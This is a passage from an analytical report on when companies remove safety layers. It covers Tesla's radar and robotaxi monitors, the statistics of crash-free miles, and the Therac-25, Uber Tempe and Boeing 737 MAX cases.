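| Operating area | Mapped parts of five cities | Almost anywhere in North America |
| Roads and speeds | Surface streets, mostly at lower speeds | Mostly highways, at higher speeds |
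| Software | Waymo's own | Tesla's own |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |

Tesla's software looks safer than it is because supervising drivers prevent some of its crashes. But it may look worse in comparison with Waymo's because it can be used almost anywhere, while Waymo can avoid places its cars can't handle. Statisticians can adjust for road type if both companies provide the data. Any remaining difference could still come from the software, the sensors or both, because there are only two fleets and each uses its own software.

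Tesla's robotaxis are a closer match for Waymo's, but the two fleets differ in software, operating area and the use of remote drivers. Waymo could learn more about lidar from its own recorded drives. It could retrain its software to work without lidar, replay the drives with the lidar data removed, and count the hazards the software then misses.

### Comparing Teslas with and without radar

Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in late April 2021, which made a much better comparison possible. Cars built shortly before and after the change were nearly the same age and presumably had similar buyers. Researchers could compare their crash rates for the period before Tesla stopped using the radar in the older cars. They should include crashes during manual driving, since radar also helped with emergency braking. They would also have to allow for other differences at the time,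 such as the new cars' lower Autosteer speed limit and longer following distance.

Another approach is to follow the same cars before and after Tesla switched off their radar. This keeps the car and usually the driver the same, but the weather, traffic and software may change. Cars that never had radar can show how much crash rates would have changed anyway. Here is an example with invented numbers:

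| Crashes per 100 million miles | Before the switch-off | After the switch-off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that lost radar | 50 | 48 | 4% fewer |
| Cars that never had radar | 60 | 48 | 20% fewer |

The crash rate of the cars that lost radar fell slightly, to 48, but this does not show that radar was useless. If radar had stayed on and their rate had fallen by the same 20% as the other group's, it would have been 40, so the actual rate was 20% higher than expected. The assumption that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same proportion is doubtful for 2021, when Tesla was still restoring missing functions to the new cars, so researchers should check whether the two groups had similar trends beforehand. They also need the date when each car's software stopped using radar, which may be earlier than the date when a technician unplugged it.

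Smaller effects take more crashes to detect. Suppose poor visibility is involved in 3% of major collisions, and losing radar doubles those crashes. Total crashes would rise by 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 18,000 crashes in each group. At one crash per 2.2 million miles, that is about 39 billion miles per group, more than the 30 billion that Tesla's whole US fleet is driven manually in a year.

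Counting only crashes in poor visibility would make a difference between the designs much easier to detect. About 25 crashes in cars with radar and 50 in cars without it would be enough to detect a doubling, and each group would need to drive less than 2 billion miles. A study that found no difference in total crashes could therefore miss a large effect in fog, glare and dust, the conditions involved in the nine crashes NHTSA is investigating. But even 2 billion miles may be more than each group drove in the short period when Tesla was selling cars without radar and still using it in older ones.

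Insurance claims could help because they are more common than airbag crashes. If 6% of cars have a collision claim each year, following about 29,000 cars in each group for a year would be enough to detect a 10% difference in claims. But many claims involve scrapes in car parks or other drivers' mistakes, so insurers should look separately at crashes in which the Tesla hit something ahead of it. Insurance figures grouped only by make and model, like the IIHS figures that Koopman cites, would not separate the 2021 cars with radar from those without it.

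Tesla is in the best position to do the study, since it knows each car's sensors, software history and mileage. NHTSA requested much of this information during its phantom-braking investigation but published no such comparison. Even a good study would measure only how much safety the 2021 radar added to the software of that period. A modern radar with today's software could add more or less.

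## How many miles justify removing the human safety monitor?

The number of miles depends on which kind of harm a company wants to rule out. About six million driverless miles without an injury crash would be good evidence that a robotaxi injures people no more often than human drivers do. Similar evidence for deaths would require about 250 million miles without a fatal crash. Tesla began removing safety monitors in January 2026 and had driven 380,000 miles without them by late July, which is too few to settle the question even for ordinary crashes. But a company can't collect driverless miles until it removes the monitor, so it has to base the first removal on other evidence.

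### How Tesla removed its monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. A monitor rode in the passenger seat. Motorhead reports that Tesla began removing monitors from only some cars on 22 January 2026. It took until August for the whole Austin fleet to appear to be running without them, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

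Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as unsupervised. Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver.

The fleet stayed small for the first year. In July 2026 an analyst asked Tesla why it still had dozens of cars rather than hundreds, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). The service in Houston and the Florida cities kept to quieter neighbourhoods outside the city centres. By December the fleet had more than 1,300 vehicles, according to a crowd-sourced tracker that Kothari cites. They include the Cybercab, a two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals.

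Tesla has published several mileage figures that don't all measure the same thing. The October 2025 figure comes from VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* of an earnings call, and the September 2026 figure comes from James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

| Date of statement | Miles | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 250,000 | Austin, with nobody in the driver's seat but a monitor in the car |
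| July 2026 | 380,000 | No monitor in the car |
| September 2026 | Over 1 million | No monitor in the car |
| December 2026 | 10 million | "Autonomous" miles, possibly including monitored ones |

Tesla hasn't said whether the 10 million includes miles with a monitor or driver. All of them could be driverless, because the driverless total roughly doubled during September, to nearly 2 million, and would have reached about 10 million by early December if it kept doubling every four weeks.

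Remote operators can still drive a Tesla robotaxi after its monitor is removed. Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote operator was driving, and in four of them the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. That suggests remote operators mostly rescue stuck cars, which was only part of the monitor's job and doesn't prevent a crash at 30 mph.

Remote help is also vulnerable to common-cause failure, since one event can leave many cars needing it at once. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars.

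### What a clean record can prove

On the July earnings call, Tesla (2026) said its 380,000 unsupervised miles had "zero notable incidents". If this means no crashes at all, the rule of three gives the highest crash rate reasonably consistent with that record.

If crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore produce at least one crash in n miles more than 95% of the time, so after n miles with no crashes, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For 380,000 crash-free miles, the limit is about one crash per 127,000 miles.

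How good that is depends on the type of crash. In 2023, US police recorded about 6.1 million crashes, including about 1.7 million that injured somebody, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. The table compares the resulting crash and injury-crash rates, and a death rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles, with what 380,000 clean miles can establish.

| Event | Human rate | Upper limit after 380,000 clean miles | Clean miles needed to rule out a rate above the human one |
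|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | One per 530,000 miles | 4 times the human rate | 1.6 million |
| Injury crash | One per 1.9 million miles | 15 times the human rate | 5.7 million |
| Death | One per 83 million miles | About 660 times the human rate | 250 million |

A fleet of average human drivers would have about an even chance of covering 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash, and an 82% chance without an injury crash. A clean record over that distance is mildly encouraging, but many mediocre systems would achieve it too. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, called Tesla's record "a huge validation" of the company's approach and evidence that cars can drive safely with just cameras.

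Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation introduced this argument to the field in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. To demonstrate that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars, and will need other methods.

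A single death raises the distance needed from 250 million miles to nearly 400 million, because the upper limit after one event is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n.

The rule also assumes that the crash rate stays the same, but Tesla keeps changing the software, adding cities and introducing new vehicles. In July its robotaxis were running early builds of the next major version of FSD, which included about 40% of the planned improvements. These changes may well make the cars safer, but miles driven on old software in a quiet suburb are weaker evidence about new software in a city centre.

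### The reported crashes

Walford describes two filings that appear to contradict Elluswamy's statement to investors that any reports about Tesla's driverless cars involved others hitting them while they were stationary. In one, a remote operator in Houston drove a Model Y onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. In the other, a car in Dallas turned into a parking entrance and hit a metal chain. Both reports date from mid-May to mid-June, before the call. Elluswamy's statement could be technically right if both cars had a monitor aboard, but Tesla was promoting its service in both cities as unsupervised. Neither crash was serious, so "zero notable incidents" is easier to defend than his description of the reports.

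Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. Tesla did not claim an incident-free record when it announced its million miles in September, and such a claim would have been false by then.

The 24 driverless crashes happened over nearly 2 million miles, or about one per 83,000 miles. The human rate of one per 530,000 miles is far lower, but it leaves out the many minor crashes that drivers never report to police. Flannagan and colleagues (2023), at the University of Michigan, used vehicle data to count even minor crashes by ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, and found about one per 15,000 miles. San Francisco is a harder place to drive than a Houston suburb, so this comparison probably favors Tesla.

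Even the injury reports need careful reading. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September filing from Dallas that classifies the crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

One of the driverless crashes appears to have involved an injury. One injury crash in 2 million miles is about the human rate, but a count of one is consistent with a true rate anywhere from a small fraction of the human rate to about five times as high.

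Motorhead reports that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. It argues that crashes grew faster than mileage, but for driverless cars the opposite seems to be true. They had nine crashes over roughly 380,000 miles by the end of July, or one per 42,000 miles, and the next 15 over about 1.6 million miles, or one per 107,000. The crash counts are small and the dates don't match exactly, but there is no sign that the crash rate was getting worse.

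The Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its launch in Austin, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened while operating without a driver, at no more than about 5 mph. The two that injured people happened in high-speed tests with a test driver. Tesla apparently uses drivers for its riskier tests, so a simple count could make having a driver look dangerous.

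The public figures aren't enough to tell whether crashes became more common after Tesla removed the monitors. Customers had travelled 2.5 million paid miles by July, about 2.1 million of them with a monitor or driver. If the 19 monitored crashes happened over all of those 2.1 million miles, the rate was one per 112,000, which is better than the driverless rate. But many of those miles were in the Bay Area, where a driver uses FSD (Supervised) and Tesla would probably report crashes in a different category. In October 2025 the Bay Area had about four times as many miles as Austin. If that ratio held, the 19 crashes happened over only about 420,000 miles, or one per 22,000, and the driverless cars did much better. Newer software and easier routes could explain such an improvement, so it wouldn't show that the monitors had been useless.

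### Why monitored miles aren't driverless miles

Tesla had far more experience with its software than these totals show. By October 2025, customers had driven 6 billion miles with FSD (Supervised), according to VectorShift. But those miles, like the monitored ones in Austin, measure how safely the software and a person drive together.

Suppose that once every 20,000 miles, on average, the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and that the monitor prevents 95% of those crashes. With the monitor, the car crashes once every 400,000 miles, so it has a 54% chance of covering 250,000 miles without a crash. A company might reasonably find such a crash-free record encouraging. Without the monitor, the car would have about 12 or 13 crashes over the same distance.

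The better the monitor, the less a company can learn about the software from its crash record. Monitors' attention can also lapse, as it did in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after the company had cut its crews from two operators to one. To predict the crash rate without a monitor, a company therefore has to examine the occasions when the monitor intervened, rather than multiply its monitored crash rate by a fixed factor.

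### Replaying interventions

A raw count of interventions is a poor measure of danger. A cautious monitor may stop a car that would have been fine, and a company could improve its count by telling monitors to wait longer. Engineers can instead replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it.

Engineers can estimate how many crashes the monitor prevented by simulating what would have happened if the monitor had not taken over. They start with the car's recording of the road, the other vehicles and its own movements, and let the driving software continue from the moment of the takeover. Since other people would have reacted to what the car did, the simulation also needs models of how drivers and pedestrians behave. Engineers can run each case many times with different reactions and record how often the car crashes and how hard. They then add up the crash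 probabilities from all the cases to get the estimate.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) estimates how often Waymo's cars would have hit something without a human driver ready to intervene. Over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained driver behind the wheel, the cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects. Waymo's simulations indicated that another 29 would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. The cars therefore had one actual contact per 340,000 miles, but the estimate for the software alone is one per 130,000. By this estimate, the drivers prevented about 62% of the contacts.

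The result depends heavily on how the simulated road users behave. If they brake more promptly than real people, the software will appear safer than it is. If Waymo's simulation had missed half of the contacts that the safety drivers prevented, the true total would have been 76 instead of 47, or one per 80,000 miles.

Simulating sensors is also difficult, which matters particularly for a camera-only car. Once the simulated car leaves the path that the real car took, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have captured. Engineers can generate new images, but these may not reproduce glare or fog accurately. Or they can bypass the cameras and give the driving software the location of every object. That tests the software's decisions but hides any failure to detect an obstacle, which is the kind of failure NHTSA suspects in the crashes it is investigating.

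Replay also covers only the cases that somebody flagged. If the car ran a red light at an empty junction while the monitor was looking elsewhere, there is no intervention to replay. Companies can find some of these missed cases by searching their recordings for near misses. They can also test the simulator on incidents where nobody intervened and compare its predictions with what happened. After removing monitors from a few cars, they can compare the overall forecast with the actual number of contacts. If the simulations predicted one contact per 130,000 miles and the driverless cars have 15 in their first million, about twice the expected number, the company should probably stop expanding and find out why.

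Tesla may have done all this. Its billions of supervised miles would give it many interventions to replay, which could be much better evidence than 380,000 driverless miles. But James notes that the company hasn't disclosed detailed safety or disengagement data for its unsupervised service, so outsiders can't tell how many crashes Tesla expected when it removed the monitors.

### Waymo's removal of drivers and California's permits

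Tesla removed its first robotaxi monitors about seven months after its first monitored rides. Waymo removed its drivers more slowly. In 2017 it began testing some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, though an employee often rode in the back. It began giving a small group of customers fully driverless rides in 2019 and opened the driverless service to the public in October 2020.

By early 2020 Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles, mostly with a safety driver. That was only 8% of the 250 million needed to assess the death rate, and miles driven with a safety driver aren't direct evidence of how safe the cars are without one. So Waymo couldn't have justified removing the drivers by mileage alone either. The important difference is that, in the month it opened the service to the public, Waymo also published its estimate of the crashes those drivers had been preventing.

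Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, had covered nearly 440,000 autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, not many more than Tesla's robotaxis. According to Walford, Aurora completed a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for driverless operation on ten commercial routes. The safety case is internal, so outsiders have limited means of checking it.

California lets companies remove the driver only in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Waymo can sell driverless rides in California, but Tesla can't. Texas and Florida, where most of Tesla's robotaxis operate, have fewer restrictions.

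Permit stages are useful partly because regulators can reverse them. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still allowed the company to test with drivers.

Meeting a permit's mileage requirement doesn't show that a company's cars are safe. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a company could test cars without one. Even 50,000 driverless miles without a crash would only rule out a crash rate above one per 17,000 miles, which is close to the rate of minor crashes that Flannagan and colleagues found for ride-hailing drivers. The requirement could still screen out companies that had barely tested their cars.

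A company can limit the harm from a mistaken decision by keeping the driverless fleet small at first. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, defended the company's slow expansion in July by saying it wanted to sort out problems in a smaller fleet. For example, if the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the chance of any death would be less than 5% over 380,000 miles, but about 70% over 10 million miles.

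A fleet therefore shouldn't grow much faster than the evidence about its safety, and Tesla's fleet has grown very fast since then. Motorhead's count, published in late November, covers crashes only through the end of September. If all of Tesla's 10 million miles were driverless, about four-fifths of them came after that date.

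## Under what conditions do firms remove safety layers?

Firms seem most likely to remove a safety layer when they believe that software or a person can do the same job. Saving money is often part of the reason, but it doesn't fully explain any of the well-documented cases. In the three cases described here, the Canadian manufacturer AECL relied on software to keep a radiation machine safe, Uber relied on one employee to watch a test car, and Boeing relied on pilots to cope with a faulty sensor. None had properly tested whether the substitute would work. All three added or restored the missing layer only after people had died.

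### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. AECL, which the Canadian government owned, began selling it in late 1982. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 had circuits that monitored the electron beam independently of the computer, and mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of these protections. Leveson and Turner write that companies were increasingly doing this, either because they thought hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense or because they trusted software more. They don't establish which reason applied to AECL. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official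 body ever investigated the accidents, so information about the company's decisions is incomplete.

AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 but left out software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the number. If this was the chance per treatment, and each of the 11 machines gave 30 treatments a day on 250 days a year, the computer would select the wrong mode about once in 3,000 years, but the machines gave six overdoses in less than 20 months.

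AECL had tested the Therac-25's software less than its claims suggested. Its quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The safety analysis also cited tests under field conditions on treatment machines. If those machines included the Therac-20, their good record depended on the interlocks as well as the software. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators later linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone, so nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents. A robotaxi company can make the same mistake if it treats crash-free miles driven with a safety monitor as evidence that the software is safe without one.

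The Therac-20 had the same error as the Therac-25 but injured nobody, which is unusually good evidence of what the missing interlocks would have caught. It is less clear that they would have stopped all six overdoses, partly because nobody carefully investigated the first one.

AECL was slow to add hardware protection. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a faulty switch, modified it and told users that the machine was now safer. That November, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for additional hardware interlocks. Four of the six overdoses happened after that request. In February 1987, AECL announced changes that included a hardware shutdown circuit. Leveson and Turner explain that this circuit detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse, so it protects patients even when the software is wrong.

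### Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

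The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded its record of her movements with each change. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Having several kinds of sensor didn't help, because they all fed the same faulty software.

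Other layers could have helped, but Uber had removed or weakened them. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber was also worried about false alarms, so it had programmed its software to withhold hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound an alert.

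In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of its autonomous test cars from two operators to one. The second operator had recorded noteworthy events on a laptop, and Uber considered a new tablet simple enough for the driver to do this alone. The company told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a rival, was still using two operators.

The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing. The company had evidence that its operators didn't always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, even though it didn't often check their videos. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

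Volvo later simulated the crash with its own safety system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Before removing a safety layer, a company needs to know how often that layer works when the main system has failed. Volvo's simulation comes close to measuring this, but it covers only 20 versions of one crash and assumes that the sensors worked perfectly. The predicted impact speeds also look too low, because the system could cut speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, so a car travelling at 43 mph would still be moving at 15 mph. Even so, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that the Volvo either avoided it or slowed down significantly. Emergency braking would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less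 severe.

The value of the second operator is harder to estimate. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, but the second operator might have been looking at the laptop. Still, having a colleague in the car would probably have deterred the driver from watching television at the wheel.

Uber restored both layers when it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash. It changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take precedence. It also dropped the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now driving at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The engineers could resolve the technical conflict between the two systems once the company made it a priority.

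### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX's MCAS software without redundancy, rather than removing an existing layer. The software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Each Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. It did so more than 20 times on Lion Air 610, which crashed in Indonesia, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Investigators also attributed the second crash, in Ethiopia, to a wrong reading from a single sensor, according to SKYbrary's *B38M,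 en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing didn't rate an unwanted MCAS activation as serious enough to require redundancy. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a familiar fault and respond within four seconds, which made them the backup for the sensor. But many pilots didn't know MCAS existed. Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, and an FAA official had agreed.

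Boeing had evidence that pilots could fail as the backup for MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to it and judged the result "catastrophic". Pilots typically responded in four seconds, but a safety assessment also has to consider slow responses. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS activate at lower speeds and move the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6, but didn't update some of the safety documents.

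In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, another asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a review meeting a week later concluded that other systems would react to such a failure and that MCAS didn't need a redesign.

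Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted by World of Aviation, found that the single sensor met all certification requirements, and that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but proved wrong. The NTSB, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor could set off. Pilots in the tests therefore faced a much easier problem than the crews did.

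Comparing the two sensors would have addressed the failure in both crashes. An aircraft can usually fly safely without MCAS, so the software can switch off when the sensors disagree. If each sensor gave a falsely steep reading once in a million flights, MCAS would wrongly activate at that rate when relying on one sensor. If both sensors had to agree, it would almost never do so unless something affected both, such as a flock of birds or a maintenance error. But MCAS would be unavailable on about two flights in a million.

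Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the controls. After the crashes, the FAA required MCAS on the 737 MAX to use two sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). Boeing also limited the software to one activation in response to a wrong reading and made sure pilots could override it.

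### Testing the explanations

The table compares six common explanations for missing layers with these three cases and with Tesla's removal of radar.

| Explanation | Therac-25 | Uber | 737 MAX | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are certain, while prevented harm is rare and unseen | Possible, but undocumented | Yes, for the second operator | Yes for pilot training, but not clearly for the sensor | Probably, but the main motive is disputed |
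| A quiet record makes the layer seem idle | Possibly | No sign | No, MCAS was new to airliners | No, Tesla called radar noisy |
| False alarms make the layer unpopular | No sign | Yes, for the delayed braking | No sign | Yes |
| New software seems to replace the layer | Yes | Yes | No, pilots were the backup | Yes |
| Other people bear part of the harm | Patients | Pedestrians | Passengers and crew | Other road users |
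| Nobody has to approve the decision first | Unclear | Yes | No, the FAA certified the aircraft | Yes |

Replacement by software describes three of the four cases well. The new software may do most of what the old layer did but leave out the part that matters. Uber's system could brake, but it was designed not to brake hard in some situations where the Volvo's own system would have, and that difference was decisive in Tempe. Ordinary software testing can miss such gaps. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25's coding errors were unusual, and that most computer-related accidents come from errors in what designers told the software to do. Uber's delayed braking and Boeing's use of one sensor were both deliberate design choices, so testing the software against its design would not have caught them.

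A backup may also look independent when it isn't. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A software error could then disable the backup just when it is needed.

The cost-saving explanation best fits Uber's removal of the second operator. The company had 254 operators in Tempe, enough for 127 two-person crews or 254 cars with one person each. Managers would see that benefit on the first day, but would never see a crash that a second person had prevented. At Boeing, the clearest evidence of cost pressure concerns training and paperwork. An entry in a company database, part of a proposal to stop using the name MCAS, reads "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". Using the second sensor would have made little difference to the cost of parts, since it was already on the aircraft. It might have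 required extra certification work or training, but the evidence doesn't show that Boeing rejected it for that reason.

None of these four companies said it removed a layer because nothing ever seemed to go wrong. Managers may think this way without writing it down, so the lack of documents is only weak evidence that they don't. A long period without problems can also make a human monitor less useful even if the company keeps the monitor, and it probably affected the people who were supposed to act as layers here. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when it rarely fails. The operator in Tempe had completed that test route 73 times with the software driving.

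False alarms were part of the reason Uber and Tesla removed safety layers, but apparently not part of the reason AECL or Boeing did. This may be because needless braking on a road is annoying and dangerous, whereas a false alarm from an interlock on a radiation machine would usually just delay a treatment. Companies may therefore be quicker to weaken layers that act on their own, even when those layers prevent a lot of harm.

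A company has too little reason to keep a safety layer if other people would suffer most of the harm from removing it. Suppose that removing one saves a company $100 million a year and causes $200 million of harm, of which the company pays a quarter. The company gains $50 million while everyone else loses $150 million. That incentive existed in all four cases, but it exists for nearly every safety decision, so it can't explain why these companies removed some layers and kept others. It also doesn't fit the outcomes well, because Uber had to stop testing and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. Both companies probably underestimated the risk, rather than correctly calculating that others would bear most of the harm.

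Lack of oversight made Uber's decisions easier. Federal standards didn't require the Volvo's emergency braking, so Uber broke no rule by disabling it, and Arizona didn't require an application to test cars with someone inside. Boeing did need approval and got it, but by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing itself. The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual didn't know that the company had just made it more powerful, which made the approval much less useful as a check.

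### Drift and normalisation

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described organisations as working within three limits, beyond which they would go out of business, overload their staff or operate unsafely. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, which is much harder to see than a budget. Multiple safety layers can make this worse, because breaching one usually has no visible effect. People in different departments may each weaken a layer while assuming that the others still work.

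Uber removed or weakened several safety layers in its self-driving Volvos for practical reasons. It turned off the cars' built-in automatic braking because of radar interference, delayed its own system's braking because of false alarms, and removed the second operator to run more cars. Each change made the company more dependent on one person watching the road.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Volvo's braking catches 80% of the driving software's dangerous mistakes, the driver catches 90% of the rest, and the second operator catches half of those that remain.

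| Layers behind the driving software | Crashes per 1,000 dangerous mistakes |
|---|---|
| Volvo braking and two operators | 10 |
| Volvo braking and one operator | 20 |
| Two operators only | 50 |
| One operator only | 100 |

Removing the second operator causes 10 extra crashes if the Volvo's automatic braking is on, but 50 if it is off. A company that assesses each removal against the original design, rather than against the layers still working, will therefore underestimate the harm.

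Rasmussen's account fits the Therac-25 less well, since AECL left the interlocks out of the machine's design rather than gradually weakening them. The theory is also difficult to test. After an accident, investigators can nearly always describe earlier decisions as drift towards a limit, but Rasmussen gives no simple way to measure beforehand how close an organisation is to that limit.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how people came to accept warning signs before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals that the design did not allow for. They came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk because those flights had returned safely and a second seal backed up the first. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the people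 involved were mostly following their organisation's rules, not knowingly breaking them to save money.

Something similar may have happened at Uber, which retrained half of the operators it caught using their phones and fired the other half. The company treated the phone use as individual misconduct, when it was also evidence that a lone operator was an unreliable safety layer. Boeing's 2016 review is another partial match, because its staff examined a warning through the normal process and decided it was acceptable.

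AECL, by contrast, didn't believe that overdoses had happened, so it wasn't accepting them as normal. It told hospitals in Yakima, Washington, and Tyler, Texas, that overdoses were impossible, and suggested that Tyler might have an electrical problem. Better reporting might have helped AECL, but Uber and Boeing already had relevant reports and needed to interpret them differently.

### What accidents can't show

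These cases are famous because they ended in accidents, so they can't show how often removing a layer does harm. Suppose that companies remove 1,000 layers, and cost is a motive in 900 of the removals. If nine of those 900 and one of the other 100 lead to a serious accident, the accident rate is 1% whether or not the company wanted to save money. Someone who saw only the 10 accidents would find a cost motive in nine of them, and could wrongly conclude that removing a layer to save money is more dangerous than removing it for other reasons.

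Hindsight also makes a missing layer look more important than it may have seemed at the time. Investigators start with a crash and look for anything that could have prevented it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigation listed nine contributing factors in the crash, and the single sensor was only part of that list. Investigators would probably also find untested assumptions in many projects that never had an accident.

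Cost wasn't the only motive in any of these cases. AECL trusted its software, Uber had a real radar conflict, and Boeing believed that pilots would cope. The cases are most useful for showing how a removal can go wrong and suggesting what to check, such as whether the replacement works when the main system has failed. To find out which motives predict harm, researchers would need to compile a list of removals without knowing how each one turned out, and include the many that nobody outside the company heard about.

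## When has a safety layer been removed on good evidence?

The best example is the decision to let twin-engine airliners fly ocean routes that had required three or four engines. Regulators knew how often engines failed, relaxed the rule in steps and could reverse an approval. US nuclear regulators also let operators remove some protection, but they rely more on calculation. The accident record showed no clear harm after airlines dropped the flight engineer, but it was too small to rule out a moderate increase in accidents.

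### Twin-engine flights over oceans

If one engine fails, a four-engine airliner still has three, but a twin has only one and needs an airport within reach. In 1953 US regulators required aircraft with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, at the speed the aircraft can fly with one engine out. They exempted three-engine aircraft in 1964, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). ETOPS originally stood for "extended twin-engine operations", meaning flights beyond the 60-minute limit.

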